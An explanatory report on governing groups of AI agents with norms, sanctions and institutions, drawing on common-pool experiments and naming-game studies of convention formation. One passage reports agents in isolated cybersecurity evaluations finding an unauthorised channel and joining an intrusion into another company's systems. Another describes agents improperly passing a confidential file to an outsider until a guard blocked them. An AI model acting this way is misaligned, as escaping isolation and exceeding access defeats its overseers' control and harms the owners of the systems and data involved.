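# Can norms, sanctions and conventions govern societies of AI agents?

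## Conventions, norms and institutions, and why they are proposed for AI agents

An AI agent is a program, now usually driven by a large language model, that observes an environment, chooses actions and acts over many steps. Organisations increasingly run agents in groups, whose members often depend on the same budget, database or machine. Some researchers propose governing these groups as people govern themselves, with conventions, norms, sanctions and institutions. The idea draws on philosophy, economics and political science, and it also has a history in computer science. Multi-agent research is decades older than today's language models, and *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) counts norm emergence and social organisation among the field's basic concepts.

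A population can fail even when every member follows its instructions. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four agents play small electricity users that also generate power. By day each agent had a surplus of 7.25 kWh, which it could keep in a private battery or give to a shared reserve. At night each needed 10 kWh. An agent that kept its whole surplus was still 2.75 kWh short and could request the rest from the reserve. If all four did this, they would need 11 kWh a night from the reserve.

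The reserve regrew much as a fish stock does. Each day it gained rS(1 − S/K), where S is the energy in the reserve, K is its capacity and r sets the speed of regrowth. The gain is largest, at rK/4, when the reserve is half full. In the scarcest setting, K was 60 kWh and r was 0.611, so the reserve could regrow by at most 9.17 kWh a day, while demand was 11 kWh. The agents could have closed the gap by switching off some flexible demand. Each was instructed to keep its own electricity service going throughout the run, a complete simulation of 24 rounds. The researchers mentioned in the prompt that heavy use could reduce future capacity for the whole group, but they did not ask for restraint, and the agents could neither communicate nor see what the others had taken.

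When regrowth covered demand, the reserve lasted. In the scarcest setting, the agents drained it to half a kilowatt-hour or less in 29 of 30 runs (ten each with populations of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3). The agents bore the consequences themselves, needing over nine tenths of their backup grid power in the second half of the run. In the researchers' calculations, a single planner with the same reserve and available actions kept the reserve healthy. So did four purely selfish optimisers if they valued service in the next round at 95% of service now. At 90%, they ran the reserve down at least as far as the language models had.

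The language models thus behaved like impatient optimisers, though Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say this describes the trajectory and not what happens inside any model. Poor planning, a weak grasp of how the reserve regrows or a failure to coordinate could each have produced it. The cause matters when choosing rules, because a cap would help in all three cases, while a threat of future penalties might do little for an agent that plans badly. Telling the models to reason harder greatly reduced the shortfall for Gemini but made no clear difference for the other two. The experiment used one prompt and four copies of one model at a time, and it included no remedy.

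The same failure can occur in an ordinary office. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), describes a team of agents that share a daily pool of credit for calls to an outside software service. Each agent spends freely because spending advances its task. The credit runs out long before the daily reset, and all the agents' work stops, including the work of those that used little.

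### Conventions and norms

David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) starts from coordination problems, in which each person wants to do whatever the others do. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and neither solution is better. On Lewis's analysis, a regularity is a convention of a population when its members conform to it, expect one another to conform, and prefer to conform as long as the others do, although some other regularity would have worked as well. The most important condition is that this preference depends on what the others do. Everyone eats, sleeps and breathes, but these regularities are not conventions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because people would do these things regardless of what others did.

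A convention needs no outside enforcement, because anyone who departs from it alone is worse off. A driver who switches to the other side of the road, for example, risks a crash. The same applies to agents that write dates into a shared file. Any format works if they all use it, and an agent that uses a different one mainly causes its own entries to be misread.

The energy reserve poses a harder problem. An agent that takes its full 2.75 kWh while the others hold back gets a complete night's service and bears only part of the later shortage. Here the group needs a norm, a shared standard of what its members ought to do, which some would gain by breaking and which others uphold. Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), analyses social norms as conditional preferences. A person who knows of a norm prefers to follow it provided she believes both that enough others follow it (an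 empirical expectation) and that enough others think she ought to follow it and may punish her if she does not (a normative expectation). On this account, she would stop complying if she lost either belief, even if her private opinion of the norm stayed the same.

The agents in the energy simulation had no basis for either expectation, because they could not see one another's withdrawals and had no way to express approval or complain. Bicchieri's account also suggests a way to study programs without first deciding whether they have beliefs. An experimenter can change the information an agent receives about what others do, or about what they approve of, and see whether its behavior changes.

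### Sanctions and institutions

A sanction is a reward or penalty for keeping or breaking a norm or rule, such as a fine or a refusal to deal with the offender again. When the same two parties meet repeatedly, each can punish the other's last betrayal. In a larger group, the victim may never meet the culprit again, so someone else has to impose the punishment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's curriculum unit *Cooperative Infrastructure* compares this to crowd-sourcing the punishment.

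Definitions of institutions usually start with the economist Douglass North, who in *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990) called them the rules of the game in a society. He included formal rules such as laws, informal constraints such as norms and conventions, and how each is enforced. A narrower definition is more useful for software, where an institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and procedures that sets out who may do what, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) uses "algorithmic institution" in about this sense, for the system around agents that informs them of the rules, records who has authority for what, constrains or rewards actions, and determines what happens after an intervention.

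North's wider picture still matters because informal practice does not always support the formal rules. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) illustrates this with an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents through cybersecurity evaluations in which they were supposed to be isolated. The agents found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and developed conventions and a division of labour. About 700 of them then took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The conventions coordinated the agents effectively, but on something that nobody had authorised.

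### A grammar for rules

A rule like "Don't drain the reserve" is too vague to be any use to a programmer, or much use to an agent. In *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom broke institutional statements into five parts: who the statement covers, whether they must, must not or may do something, what the action is, when the statement applies, and what happens if someone breaks it. Ostrom, a political scientist, studied how communities sustain fisheries and pastures, and drew eight design principles from the cases that lasted.

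Here is one possible rule for the energy reserve: *an agent connected to the reserve must not request more than 2 kWh on a night when the reserve holds less than 45 kWh, or else the operator refuses its requests on the following night.*

| Part | Question | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attributes | Who? | an agent connected to the reserve |
| Deontic | Must, must not or may? | must not |
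| Aim | Do what? | request more than 2 kWh |
| Conditions | When? | on a night when the reserve holds less than 45 kWh |
| Or else | What follows a breach? | the operator refuses its requests on the following night |

Four agents that follow this rule together take at most 8 kWh on such nights, less than the reserve's maximum regrowth of 9.17 kWh.

The grammar also classifies statements by which of its five parts they contain. A statement with all five is a rule. One without the "or else" is a norm in Crawford and Ostrom's sense, since others may well disapprove of a greedy agent but nobody has fixed the consequence in advance. A statement that also lacks the "must not" is a shared strategy, which describes what agents in that position do. Lewis's conventions fit this last category well.

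For Crawford and Ostrom, an "or else" counts only if a collective decision has set the penalty and further norms or rules give somebody the job of monitoring compliance and imposing it. A penalty clause in a prompt is therefore not enough to make a rule. The example would also need an operator that measures requests and can refuse them, and rules that define the operator's duties.

### Taking too much and giving too little

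The energy reserve is a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep users out, and what one user takes is gone for the others. Fisheries, pastures and the pool of credit in the Australian report have the same structure. It is also hard to keep people from using a public good, such as street lighting or a published correction to a shared database, but one person's use leaves no less for others. A group ruins a common-pool resource by taking too much from it, but loses a public good by contributing too little. The reserve also resembles a public good in part, because the agents could add their daytime surplus to it.

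Economists study the second problem with the public goods game. Suppose that four players hold 10 tokens each and may contribute any number to a pot, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally among them. Each token contributed returns only 0.4 to its contributor, so a player who cares only about their own tokens contributes nothing. If all four do this, each ends with 10 tokens, although each would have 16 if they all contributed everything. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that player keeps 10 and receives 12 from the pot, for a total of 22, while the others end with 12 each. The player who contributed nothing is a free rider, an agent that enjoys a collective benefit without contributing to it.

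Punishment can deter free riders, but it also costs the punisher. Suppose any player can spend 3 tokens to remove 9 from another. Free riding gained the offender 6 tokens (22 instead of 16), so a reliable loss of 9 makes it unprofitable. Once the offender contributes again, each of the other three players receives 4 extra tokens a round. The punisher spent 3 tokens to bring this about and the other two spent nothing, so each of the three prefers that someone else punish. Leaving the cost of punishment to others is called second-order free riding, and it can make a system of sanctions fail even when the penalties would work if someone imposed them. An institution may avoid this problem by paying an enforcer out of common funds or by automating the penalty, but the enforcer must then be funded and controlled.

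### When a penalty deters

The basic arithmetic of deterrence, familiar from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), fits on one line. Let g be what an agent gains by breaking a rule, p the probability that the enforcer detects the breach, and F the size of the penalty. A breach brings g − pF on average, and compliance brings nothing extra. The penalty deters when

p × F > g.

If breaking a rule gains an agent 10 and the penalty is 30, the probability of detection must exceed one third to deter it. If one in four breaches is detected, the expected penalty is 7.5, and the agent still gains 2.5 on average. If one in two is detected, the expected penalty is 15, and the agent loses 5 on average. Doubling the penalty to 60 lowers the required probability to one sixth, which is why heavy penalties are appealing where monitoring takes a lot of resources.

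The condition assumes that the agent values the payoff. People mind losing money, but a language model that reads "you have lost 30 points" has a reason to avoid the loss only to the extent that its training or instructions make it act to keep points. Törnberg also warns that agents may respond to incentives in unfamiliar ways. Researchers therefore need to measure whether p × F predicts a given model's behaviour.

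The agent must also foresee the penalty and give it weight. Suppose that the penalty of 30 arrives ten rounds after the breach and that the agent discounts the future by 10% a round. The penalty then counts for about 10.5 when the agent decides, so the chance of detection must be about 96% for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain of 10. With a discount of 5% a round, a 56% chance is enough. The energy populations resembled selfish optimisers at the impatient end of this range, so a prompt penalty may deter agents like them more than a large one.

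Finally, the agent must be unable to escape. If a caught agent remains within reach only half the time, the expected penalty halves and the required probability of detection rises from one third to two thirds. If it remains within reach less than a third of the time, even certain detection would not be enough. Among people this problem is limited to fugitives, but it is close to normal for software because, as Törnberg stresses, operators can copy an agent, replace it or run it under a changing identity, which weakens both reputations and obligations. He would hold persistent human or organisational operators accountable and keep records of what their agents did. The Cooperative AI Foundation points to agent identifiers, perhaps issued with government backing, that would let others avoid agents with no verifiable identity or a bad history.

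### Blocking an action or penalising it

A bank can fine customers who overdraw, or it can program the cash machine to refuse the withdrawal. Researchers on multi-agent systems call the second approach regimentation, in which the designer makes the forbidden action impossible. The first is enforcement, which leaves the action possible but detects breaches and attaches consequences to them. The deterrence condition applies only to enforcement. If the reserve's software rejects every request above 2 kWh, the limit holds whether or not the agent fears a penalty, plans ahead or will still exist tomorrow.

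An experiment by Abdullah X shows that a count of breaches cannot distinguish agents that follow a rule from agents that are blocked from breaking it. An agent working for one organisation held a confidential file that it was not allowed to pass to a more attractive outside specialist without authorisation. With no rule in place, the agent improperly shared the file in 46 of 384 episodes. A detailed written rule in the prompt reduced this to zero, and the agents attempted no forbidden transfers. A software guard that checked each action against the file's original permissions also reduced it to zero, but only by blocking forbidden transfers that agents attempted in 51 episodes. In 44 of those, the agent went on to finish the task by a permitted route. If the guard or the written rule were removed, nothing else would prevent improper transfers. Only one model made decisions in each episode,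 so the experiment is evidence about the two mechanisms but provides little evidence about populations.

Regimentation is often the better choice for a numerical cap, but it requires somebody who controls the environment and a rule that software can check. Software can check "Do not request more than 2 kWh" but not "Do not mislead a trading partner", and a designer who tries to block every misleading message will also block a good deal of honest business. Enforcement can take circumstances into account afterwards, but it lets some harm happen first.

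For shared resources, Reid and colleagues recommend combining quotas or prices built into the infrastructure, which limit use in advance, with automatic throttling or a general pause when total use crosses a threshold. They see little hope in voluntary restraint between organisations, because if one organisation configures its agents to hold back, less scrupulous agents will soon take what it leaves.

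### The case for designing institutions

Most work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, deals with one model at a time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people rate a model's replies and developers train it to give the kinds of replies those people prefer. *Institutional AI* (2026), by several of the researchers behind the energy simulation, argues that such training may have limited effect on what agents do in real deployments. It proposes adding "system-level alignment", the study of how roles, incentives, observability and accountability shape agents' behaviour. Researchers disagree over how far such arrangements could replace well-disposed models.

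*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, gives the fullest statement about sanctions. It was a spotlight paper of the AI4GOOD workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The paper describes codebases, databases and computing power that agents share as "artificial commons", where familiar failures can recur, including free riding, over-extraction, costly enforcement, and cascades in which one punishment sets off another. It first argues that safety research should evaluate models within the institutions they operate in. In the energy simulation, for example, the same models under the same prompt preserved the reserve when it regrew quickly and emptied it when it regrew slowly. A test of single replies would have revealed no problem in either case.

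Their other main claim is that sanctions are separate from the functions that make them "interpretable, legitimate, proportional, and reversible". Refusing an agent's requests for a night is a sanction whether or not it has these properties. It is interpretable if the agent can connect the refusal with its excessive request, and legitimate if whoever set the cap had the authority to do so. It is proportional if the institution treats an excess of a tenth of a kilowatt-hour differently from an excess of five, and reversible if the institution restores access to an agent that it cut off by mistake.

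The deterrence condition suggests that AI agents need these functions too, at least for correcting mistakes. Suppose that the enforcer also penalises compliant agents, with probability e. A compliant agent then expects an average penalty of eF, and the condition becomes (p − e) × F > g. With the gain of 10 and the penalty of 30 as before, and one compliant agent in ten wrongly penalised, the required probability of detection rises from 33% to 43%. An appeal that reverses wrongful penalties brings it back down. Proportionate penalties have a similar justification. If the penalty is the same for any excess, an agent that is going to exceed the cap anyway has no reason to keep the excess small.

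Legibility is more contentious. Reid and colleagues want to hide the thresholds that trigger automatic throttling from agents, so that the agents cannot game them. But an agent that does not know where a threshold lies also cannot learn much from crossing it. In a separate test with agents sharing a resource, Abdullah X found that telling them the size of a cap changed what they requested, even though the cap itself was the same.

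The position paper presents an argument and a research agenda, which calls for tests across repeated dilemmas that vary the model, the task, the resource, the make-up of the group, the means of enforcement and the routes to repair. AI agents suit such tests unusually well because a researcher can run matched populations under different rules, which nobody can do with human communities. But *Artificial Institutions* (2026) points out that the order in which agents act, whom they can contact and how the simulation combines their choices are already rules, so a researcher who does not vary them may attribute to the model an effect that the rules produced.

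Törnberg strongly supports the programme but treats theories of human institutions only as a starting point for it. The people in human institutions have bodies that can be imprisoned, lasting identities and years of experience of being reprimanded. An AI agent may have none of these, or only an imitation learned from text. If a population of agents does better under a convention, a norm or a rule, did the agents change their behaviour because of it, and would the change last once they could gain by breaking the rule and could easily leave?

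## Conventions that arise without a rule-maker: the naming game

A convention needs no enforcement once it exists, but it is less obvious how a population arrives at one, particularly if nobody announces a choice and no member can see what the whole population is doing.

The standard model of this process is the naming game, which grew out of Luc Steels's work in the 1990s on artificial agents that build a shared vocabulary. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) describes the simplest version. Each agent keeps a list of names for the same object, and every list starts empty. At each step, a speaker and a listener are chosen at random. The speaker says a random name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener already has that name, both agents delete all their other names. If not, the listener adds the name to its list.

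Here is how four agents might reach agreement:

| Meeting | Speaker and listener | Name | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | Q (new) | Q | Q | – | – |
| 2 | 3 to 4 | M (new) | Q | Q | M | M |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | Q | Q | Q | M, Q | M |
| 4 | 3 to 2 | Q | Q | Q | Q | M |
| 5 | 2 to 4 | Q | Q | Q | Q | M, Q |
| 6 | 4 to 1 | Q | Q | Q | Q | Q |

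After six meetings M has disappeared, and it cannot return because agents invent names only when their lists are empty. The result depended on luck. In the fourth meeting, agent 3 had both names and happened to say Q. If it had said M, agent 2 would have added M to its list, and the two names would have been equally common again.

In a large population, the number of competing names first grows, then falls as matches eliminate some of them, and finally one name takes over quickly. The number of meetings this takes grows roughly as N^(3/2), where N is the number of agents. A population four times as large therefore needs about eight times as many meetings, or twice as many per agent. Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli found in 2015 that people playing a naming game in the laboratory also settled on shared names, although none could see the whole group.

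### Language models as players

In the classical game, a programmer writes the rule that determines an agent's next choice after a match or a mismatch. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) let language models choose instead. Their populations usually had 24 agents, all copies of one model: Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At each step, the program paired two agents at random, and each picked a name from a pool of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

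The prompt described a game between two players and did not mention a population. It listed up to five of the agent's most recent encounters, with both players' choices and the resulting points, and asked what "Player 1" should pick next. The program shuffled the list of letters each time so that no letter benefited from always coming first. Two agents that choose at random from ten letters match one time in ten, so at first each loses an average of 35 points per meeting (0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50), compared with a gain of 100 once everyone uses the same letter.

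Populations of all four models eventually agreed on a single letter. Three of the models did so by population round 15, and Llama 2 took longer. If a population round has as many meetings as there are agents, as the group's later work defines it, 15 rounds are 360 meetings, or about 30 per agent. Llama 3 populations of up to 200 agents also converged, in a similar number of rounds, and so did populations that chose from all 26 letters.

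Flint Ashery and colleagues report that the agents often treated the other player as an opponent and sometimes accepted a loss to reduce that player's score, yet agreement still emerged.

### A bias that appears only in the group

Over many runs, some letters won far more often than others, although the letters are interchangeable and each should win about equally often. The favourites differed between models. Agents' first choices explain part of this bias. When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose A first, and their populations settled on A. With the ten-letter pool, which left out A, Llama 2 and Claude agents showed no significant preference in their first choices, but their populations still favoured certain letters.

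To find out where this came from, the researchers reduced the pool to two names, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Yet all 40 Llama 3.1 populations settled on M. The researchers call this collective bias.

The bias comes from how agents respond to their own histories. After a match, a Llama 3.1 agent repeated the successful letter 99.4% of the time. After a mismatch, it switched 97.3% of the time. Up to this point it treated the two letters alike, but after two failures it favored M. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next in 85% of trials, while one that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q in only 45%. Averaged over the likely histories, the chance of choosing M at the third encounter was 56%. Agents then met M more often, matched on it more often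 and repeated it more often, until Q disappeared.

"Unbiased" in this work therefore means only that an agent is equally likely to choose each option on its first choice. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), which places 16 agents on fixed networks, likewise reports that 2,000 choices by agents without memories were close to uniform. This check rules out a strong initial preference, but a Llama 3.1 agent would pass it and still lean towards M two encounters later.

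The evidence for collective bias varies in strength. Claude populations chose M in 26 of 40 runs, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. When Llama 3 populations chose between F and J, F won 24 of 40 runs, which is well within the range expected by chance. Chance cannot plausibly explain the results for Llama 3 and 3.1 on Q and M, which were 40 out of 40 each.

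### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

A convention can end even though nobody gains by leaving it. In a second experiment, Flint Ashery and colleagues started with populations whose agents all used the same letter, then introduced committed agents, which always played the other letter even when they lost points for it. The critical mass is the smallest number of committed agents that makes the rest switch.

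| Model | First choices of M | Runs that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

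Claude's figure, 21%, is close to the figure for people. Centola and colleagues found in 2018 that a committed minority of about a quarter could overturn a convention in human groups. The other models' figures are much higher or much lower. Moving a Llama 2 population took 16 of 24 agents, a two-thirds majority, whereas a single agent in 48 could move a Llama 3 population from Q to M. The Llama 3 figures are not strictly comparable with the rest, because those agents remembered only three encounters and the researchers did only three runs per condition, compared with ten for the other models.

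The zero for Llama 3.1 is the strangest result in the table, because a population that began in full agreement on Q abandoned it with no committed agents present. A match on Q earns as many points as a match on M, and agents lose points for mismatches, so no agent stood to gain from the change. Lewis's account explains why self-interested agents would keep a convention. However, these agents sometimes departed from it, and the others' responses to the resulting mismatches moved the population to M.

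Even when a convention needs no enforcement against self-interest, designers may still have to protect it from a few stubborn or malicious agents. How much protection it needs depends on the model and the convention.

### Do the models already know the game?

The text used to train language models probably includes research on naming games. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may therefore have reproduced a result from their training data. They gave 14 models the rules of the experiment and asked, ten times each, whether the set-up resembled any known theory, what to do after a match, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, but still many, predicted convergence.

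They also object that the simulation code makes agents keep only the last matched name, which makes further matches on that name trivial. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defend that rule as a standard part of the naming game. But according to the original paper, the language-model agents remember their recent encounters whether or not the names matched. If so, the habit of repeating a match came from the models, and only the first objection is serious.

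The reply's best argument is that all the models tested, when asked whether they faced one player or a population, answered every time that they faced one player. A model with that belief would advise locking in the first letter that works. If agents did that, different pairs would settle on different letters and the population would never agree. Agreement requires agents to give up a letter that has worked when they meet others who use a different one. The reply also cites the committed minorities, which an agent that simply recited "keep the winning convention" would have ignored. If agents had followed that rule, Llama 3.1 populations would not have abandoned Q by themselves.

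These arguments are strong against the claim that the models memorised a script for the whole population, but weaker against the more modest objection that they learned from text to repeat what works and to copy the other player after a failure. Agents with those two habits could produce everything in the experiment, including the minority effect. The population-level result would still be genuine, in that no agent aimed at it, but we could infer little from it about how the same models behave in situations that do not resemble a textbook game.

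A better test would change the game so that the familiar behaviour is no longer rewarded. Barrie and Törnberg suggest a completely new game, since disguising the old one with unusual symbols is unlikely to hide its structure. They also mention looking inside the model for signs that it recognises the game. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, built altered games into SILICA, a set of five environments that he ran with twelve open-weight models. In one version of the naming game, agents are rewarded for choosing different names.

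His clearest evidence about memory comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a split of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally both get nothing after a rejection. In the altered version, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting, so it should refuse any lower offer. Only one of the twelve models set its cut-off at 40. Another had no cut-off until the payoffs changed, and then used the value known from human experiments. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already seen signs of this problem in informal trials in early 2024, when most models cited the existing literature as the basis for their ultimatum choices. The researchers chose the naming game partly because the literature contains no answer about which name should win.

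In Bin Tareaf's naming game, agents agreed quickly in large part because they all saw the ten names in the same order. When he gave each agent its own random order, agreement took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long in seven of eight models and became unreliable in the eighth. This control overturned his first explanation, that the agents seemed to agree without negotiating because they shared a preference among the names. It also showed that most of the models could still reach agreement by interacting, without a shared order.

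Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so this result supports their claim that interaction helps produce conventions, but it does not show where the agents' habits came from. Convention formation was also the only finding that Bin Tareaf rated as robust across his 9,115 runs, though one model stopped forming conventions when he presented each agent's persona as a table instead of a sentence.

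### When agents can see everyone's choice

Agents in the naming game know only their own encounters. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (2025; final version in *Science Advances*, 2026), instead tested agents that could see the whole group's current choices. Half the agents in a group started with one of two arbitrary options and half with the other. The program repeatedly picked one agent, showed it a list of all the other agents with their current choices, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps, received no points, and were not told to agree. The researchers used the letters k and z as options and swapped them at random, because the models strongly preferred "yes" to "no".

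In groups of 50, with about ten updates per agent, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 simulations. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. The difference lies in how strongly an agent follows the majority. Let N₊ be the number of agents that support the first option and N₋ the number that support the second, and define the balance of opinion as m = (N₊ − N₋)/N. It runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when the group is evenly split. For nearly all of the models, the probability that an agent chooses the first option was close to

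P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β is the majority force. Suppose that 30 of 50 agents support the first option, so that m is 0.2. An agent with β = 0 ignores the others and picks that option half the time. With β = 1 it does so 60% of the time, and with β = 3, 77%. Physicists use the same formula to describe how atoms in a magnet align with their neighbours.

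If β is below 1, no lasting majority forms, because random choices break up any lead as fast as it builds. Above 1, one option pulls ahead, but complete agreement requires a larger β. Once a group agrees, each agent picks the other option with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), which is close to e^(−2β) when β is large. In a group of 50 with β = 1, about six agents dissent in each round, meaning one update of the whole group. With β = 3, about one agent dissents every eight rounds. In a group of N agents, the expected number of dissenters per round falls below one when β exceeds about ½ ln N, the threshold that De Marzo and colleagues derive. It is 1.96 for 50 agents and about 3.5 for 1,000.

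Larger groups therefore need a stronger majority force. But in most models the force weakened as the group grew and the list in the prompt got longer. The critical group size is the size at which the force falls to the threshold needed for agreement. It was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's force was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study. The time to agreement grows with the logarithm of N below the critical size but exponentially above it, so groups above that size never agree in practice. To illustrate this, the researchers had a group of 150 Llama 3 agents split whenever it failed to agree. It broke up repeatedly until the fragments were small enough to stay together.

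Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, generally had larger critical sizes. De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with the 150 to 300 people often cited as the limit for informal human groups. The comparison is weak because, as Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, people keep groups together through relationships, shared aims and institutions. The evidence at the top of the range is also thin. For example, the timing curve for GPT-4 Turbo relies on a single simulation at 1,000 agents.

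The ten models date from 2023 and 2024, so the critical sizes are no guide to the models that companies deploy now. Researchers have mostly tested other questions since. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up preprints from the same team. In one, models that judged simple images perfectly when alone began to give wrong answers when told in the prompt that a group had chosen those answers. In the other, the team tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions about matters such as environmental policy. Groups of 50 often became stuck on positions that their members did not favour individually. A few agents programmed to insist on such a position could also persuade the others to adopt it, and the others kept it after the researchers removed those agents.

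That last result means that finding and removing bad agents may not repair a population, because the convention they established may outlast them. De Marzo himself cautions that majority-following is "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself".

### Larger groups and more predictable outcomes

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) returned to the naming game to study what happens as the population grows. Calling a language model at every meeting would have been far too slow for thousands of agents. But with two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can be in only 1,365 memory states, so the researchers measured each model's probability of choosing either word in each state and ran the simulations from these stored probabilities. They used GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1, with eleven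 pairs of words chosen for their sensitivity to social bias.

Interaction could strengthen a preference that single agents already had, create one where they had none, or reverse one. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Individual agents from all four models had almost identical tendencies when choosing between "her" and "his", yet the Phi and QwQ populations converged on "her" and the GPT-4o and Llama populations on "his".

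In small groups, early luck often decided which word won. Luck mattered less as groups grew, and beyond a certain size every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to around 10,000, for QwQ with "Black" and "White". A safety test with a handful of agents could therefore produce varied and apparently harmless outcomes, while a large deployment of the same model would reach the same outcome every time. The stored probabilities assume that every agent is a copy of one model, so the results don't cover mixtures of models.

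This result differs from that of De Marzo and colleagues, who found that large groups fail to agree, because the agents in the two experiments see different things. In De Marzo's experiment, a larger group meant a longer list in the prompt and, for most models, a weaker pull towards the majority. In the naming game, an agent remembers five encounters whether the population has 20 members or 20,000. Most of the large populations still converged, although large Llama populations failed to on two word pairs. A designer who wants agents to settle on a common file format might therefore do better to show each agent a few recent encounters than everybody's choice, though neither experiment tested this directly. Random pairing is another simplification in the naming game. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses the same stored probabilities to study agents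 connected in networks.

### People and agents in one group

Many real groups will contain people as well as agents. Chen, Liu and colleagues studied groups of 24 over 40 rounds in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026). In each round, participants met in random pairs, and both partners described the same abstract figure made of geometric pieces. They then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two were. The researchers measured consensus as the average similarity in meaning between the final descriptions.

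A group of only people scored 0.695. With three agents among the 24 members, the score was 8% higher. It fell by 23% when a third of the members were agents and by 14.5% when half were, then recovered to 0.725 when three quarters were. The agents all ran the same Qwen model. Their initial descriptions were much more alike than people's, and they changed them less in the early rounds. Agents tended to move towards the people when there were few agents in the group, but when agents made up a third or more, the people moved further towards the agents.

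The two strong agreements also differed in content. People tended to describe the figure as something familiar, and words such as "rabbit" and "sit" were still in use at the end. The agent-dominated group settled on geometric terms such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". Its human members adopted the final description but reported less agreement with it than people in the group with three agents did. High agreement can therefore hide that one part of a group has imposed its habits on the rest.

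The pattern needs replication. The reported comparisons involve three agents at the lowest proportion and six people at the highest, so each proportion appears to have been tested with only one group, and some of the difference between groups could be due to chance. The kind of model also matters, since consensus rose from 0.534 to 0.725 when the researchers repeated the one-third condition with a smaller Qwen model.

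### No temptation to defect

In all of these experiments, an agent gives up nothing by agreeing. Once a naming-game population uses Q, an agent that plays M loses 50 points instead of gaining 100, a difference of 150. The mismatch brings this penalty immediately, so no one has to detect a breach or give up anything to punish it. De Marzo and colleagues' groups used no points. The only agents that held out were the committed minorities, which researchers had programmed to ignore their losses.

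The energy reserve had the opposite incentives, since an agent gained by taking more while the others held back. A population reaches a shared name when its members repeat what worked and copy the other player after a failure, but these habits could spread overuse of a shared resource just as easily. Agents therefore need another reason to keep a norm when they gain by breaking it.

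## Norms learned from punishment: reinforcement-learning agents

Punishment can give agents a reason to follow a norm, but some agent has to do the punishing, which usually lowers its own payoff. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used a simulation in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986) to study whether a population could produce its own punishers.

### Axelrod's norms game

Axelrod gave each of 20 agents two traits: boldness, which determined how readily it broke the norm, and vengefulness, its probability of punishing a defection that it saw. Each trait took one of eight evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. When an agent had a chance to defect, the program drew a random number S between 0 and 1, the probability that each of the other agents would see the defection. The agent defected if its boldness was higher than S.

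| Event | Points for the agent |
| --- | --- |
| It defects | +3 |
| Another agent defects | −1 |
| It punishes a defector | −2 |
| Another agent punishes it for defecting | −9 |
| It punishes an agent that let a defection pass | −2 |
| Another agent punishes it for letting a defection pass | −9 |

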